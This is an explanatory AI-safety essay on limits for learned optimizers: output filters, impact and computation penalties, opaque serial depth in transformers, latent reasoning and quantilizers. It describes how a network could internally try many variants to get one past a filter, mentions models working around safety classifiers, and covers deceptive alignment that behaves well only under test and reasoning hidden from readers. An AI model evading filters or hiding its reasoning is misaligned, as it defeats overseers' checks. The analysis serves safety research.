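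Randomness does less to restrain a network that replans than one that follows a fixed plan. If an agent has to move 20 squares along a corridor and random sampling turns one move in ten into a step backward, a memorized list of 20 forward moves ends on the right square only 12% of the time. An agent that checks its position and keeps going always gets there, after 25 moves on average. The noise adds five moves, whether or not the destination is the one its designers wanted. Replanning helps less when mistakes can't be undone. In Sokoban, for example, random pushes would soon ruin the puzzle for any player.

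Output filters still block what they detect, and a penalty that an outer program applies to each plan still limits measured impact. But designers measured the filter's miss rate on outputs that were not chosen to get past it. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs and a network can predict its verdicts. If the network internally tries 300 versions of a harmful output and the misses are independent, it has a 95% chance of finding one that passes. The outer program receives only that one candidate. This case is hypothetical, but Anthropic's reports of Claude working around safety classifiers show that models sometimes look for a way past a check. Impact measures have the same weakness, because the network can look for plans whose effects the measure misses.

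### Limits that apply only during training

Other limits shape the network during training and then disappear. Developers have to rely on the network to behave the same way afterward.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping theorem applies to a mesa-optimizer as it does to any other policy, but it concerns only the true value in the training environment. In the mazes with red doors, the proxy score could match the true reward exactly, with an angle of zero between them. The rule would then correctly allow training to continue to the best available policy. But the network with that policy could still be seeking red things, and it would then fail in the maze with blue doors.

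Stopping training early could also make matters worse. Hubinger and colleagues expect that inner goals might begin as rough proxies for the training score and become more faithful to it only later, because a faithful goal needs more supporting machinery. If training stopped in between, the network would already be good at searching but would be pursuing the wrong goal. Their argument is informal, and it could fail if the more faithful goal never develops.

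A satisficing reward has a similar gap. Suppose training takes place in a yard with one car and gives full reward for any result that passes a threshold. A network that paints one car and stops earns full reward, and so does a network that paints as many cars as it can find. Even a target range, which penalizes extra pink cars, can't distinguish the two until training includes a yard with more cars. Putting a threshold in the outer score doesn't give the network a threshold of its own, so training may already have produced a maximizer without any agent building or starting one.

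Impact penalties can be in either group. Overman and Bayati's method recalculates its penalty before each action. Turner and colleagues trained agents in SafeLife with a penalty in the reward, but that penalty no longer applies after training. Whether such an agent avoids side effects in a new environment depends on what its network learned. The KL penalty in language model training has the same limitation, because it compares the model with its starting point only on the texts that come up during training.

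Testing the finished network helps with most of these failures, because developers can include blue doors and extra cars in the tests. It helps least against deceptive alignment, where a network behaves well as long as it classifies the situation as a test.

### Limiting depth

One process limit does reach inside the network. A standard transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a chain of dependent steps is too long to fit into one pass, the model has to write some of it down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure of how long a chain can be without readable steps in between:

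1. Redraw the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each one combines two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a simple function to a single number.
2. Count the operations on the longest path from input to output. Different circuits can compute the same function, so the network's depth is that of the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of answers could make a network that does a lot of serial work look shallow.
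3. Mark the points where people can read an intermediate result, such as a written token. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output performs nine operations in sequence. The first hidden layer takes two, because it multiplies the input by a weight and then applies its activation function. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs and applies its function. The output takes three, because it multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds.

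Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on that minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
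| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds, though its results for these models are 27% to 29% higher than the bounds worked out by hand. The program needs only a network's design, so developers can calculate the bound before training.

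These numbers count elementary operations, so a depth of 4,490 allows far fewer than 4,490 steps of planning. They also don't limit how many options a network compares. Finding the highest of a million scores takes only 20 rounds of pairwise comparisons, and the network can do all the comparisons in a round at once. A fairly shallow network could therefore choose among a huge number of short plans. Depth restricts plans in which each step depends on the one before, but even that restriction is partly conjectural. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that circuits of very low depth can't solve some general planning problems.

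In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested how many dependent steps small models could do without writing them down. Models that learned only from final answers managed two or three. A different training method raised this to between 15 and 18, still within a limit set by the number of layers. A low measured depth may therefore reflect a model's training more than the most steps it could learn to do.

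Designs that feed hidden states back into the network can raise the ceiling or remove it.

| Design | How the ceiling on hidden serial steps grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | With the number of layers plus the length of the text |
| Hidden chain of thought, which feeds back internal states instead of written tokens | With the number of layers times the number of hidden thoughts |
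| Memory that stores unreadable states between uses | No ceiling from the design |

If Gemma 3 1B replaced 1,000 written tokens of reasoning with 1,000 unreadable states, its ceiling would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. The Sokoban networks are recurrent, which helps explain why extra time before the first move lets them plan further. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, so their ceiling grows with the number of loops. If GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers this way, counting them once would understate how much hidden computation it can do.

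The measure also depends on a judgment about what people can read. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens mainly in a model's hidden states and that the written version is only a partial report. Part of the evidence is that hidden states can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model finishes writing its reasoning. If the text leaves out the reasoning that matters, a written token shouldn't count as a readable point, and the ceiling for an ordinary transformer is then similar to that for a hidden chain of thought.

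Wang also accepts that written reasoning is more informative when a task requires it, which is the case Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also warn that the text becomes less trustworthy as training rewards it for helping to solve problems rather than for resembling human writing. A depth limit therefore works best when someone also reads the reasoning, and it does not prevent a harmful choice that takes only a few steps.

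### Penalizing computation

Designers could go further and train networks to use as little computation as possible, in the hope that training would remove dangerous reasoning because it takes extra computation. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a theoretical version of this idea. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that does the task well for reasons of its own and might stop when those reasons change.

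Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out that doing the task well serves its purposes. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed decision to do the task well would make the circuit smaller, and it would also remove the point at which the daemon could decide otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues later offered a broader conjecture, which they call speculative, that a circuit of minimal size or depth can't be a mesa-optimizer at all. A penalty on running time should push training to find good heuristics in advance instead of leaving the search to the network.

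Readers of Christiano's post soon pointed out that some problems already contain an agent. For example, a circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning. Christiano replied that a theorem would have to exclude problems like this.

Substitutes for the real goal that take less computation are harder to exclude. The smallest circuit that matches a human at surviving and reproducing would probably pursue tasty food and friends directly, since deriving their value from reproduction takes extra computation. It would keep pursuing them in places where they no longer helped it survive or reproduce. Christiano agreed, and limited his argument to agents that do the task as a means to some further end. Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about penalties on running time, which might make inner search less likely but make the inner goal less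 faithful to the real one when a search does develop.

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, gave a counterexample that applies to Christiano's narrower question:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, and assume that the smallest circuit that handles them all works by learning a policy for each task and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one task, the policy it learns is deceptive.
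3. Combine the tasks into one large task. The smallest circuit for the large task is the one from step 1.
4. So there is a task for which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The penalty makes the whole circuit small, but the circuit's own learning procedure doesn't have to search for small policies. Steps 3 and 4 follow from the assumptions, but nobody has proved the assumptions. Critics objected that a circuit could store good responses instead of learning them. That seems less plausible as the number of tasks grows, because stored responses take up more room while a learning procedure can stay about the same size.

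A later commenter on Christiano's post found the counterexample reasonably convincing but still defended penalties on computation. If developers found a penalized form of search that was both safe and competitive with other methods, people judging a model's forecasts could give higher ratings to those produced with the same safe search. This would encourage the model to take the same precaution in its own internal learning. The commenter was unsure whether this would work when one search runs inside another, but thought it plausible enough to keep studying.

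None of this applies directly to current training, which doesn't select for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question mattered mainly as practice for more important ones, because realistic training strongly favors simple programs, which can be slow.

### Sampling from low-impact actions

A proposal from a 2019 online discussion would limit both the search and its results. The discussion began with a problem for quantilizers that imitate people. A very accurate model of a person might predict their next action with near certainty. If it gives one action a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks that action at least 99% of the time, so it has little choice.

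One participant suggested a different base distribution that would give more weight to actions with lower measured impact. When asked how this would improve on ordinary training with an impact penalty, the participant said it would be mild "on the inside of the algorithm" as well as in its effects, and so might avoid problems with inner optimizers. They added that they hadn't thought much further about how such an agent would behave.

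The outer program would be mild, since it samples from good options instead of searching for the best one. But if a trained network estimates the scores or impacts, that network could still search internally, and the program's sampling method wouldn't prevent it.

The proposal also loses much of what makes a quantilizer safe. When the base distribution comes from trusted people, a plan to have a helper secretly paint every car is rare because people hardly ever do such things. Under the new distribution, that plan gets as much weight as a harmless one if the impact measure misses it. Suppose plans like this make up 1% of the distribution and score highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick one of them 10% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always pick one.
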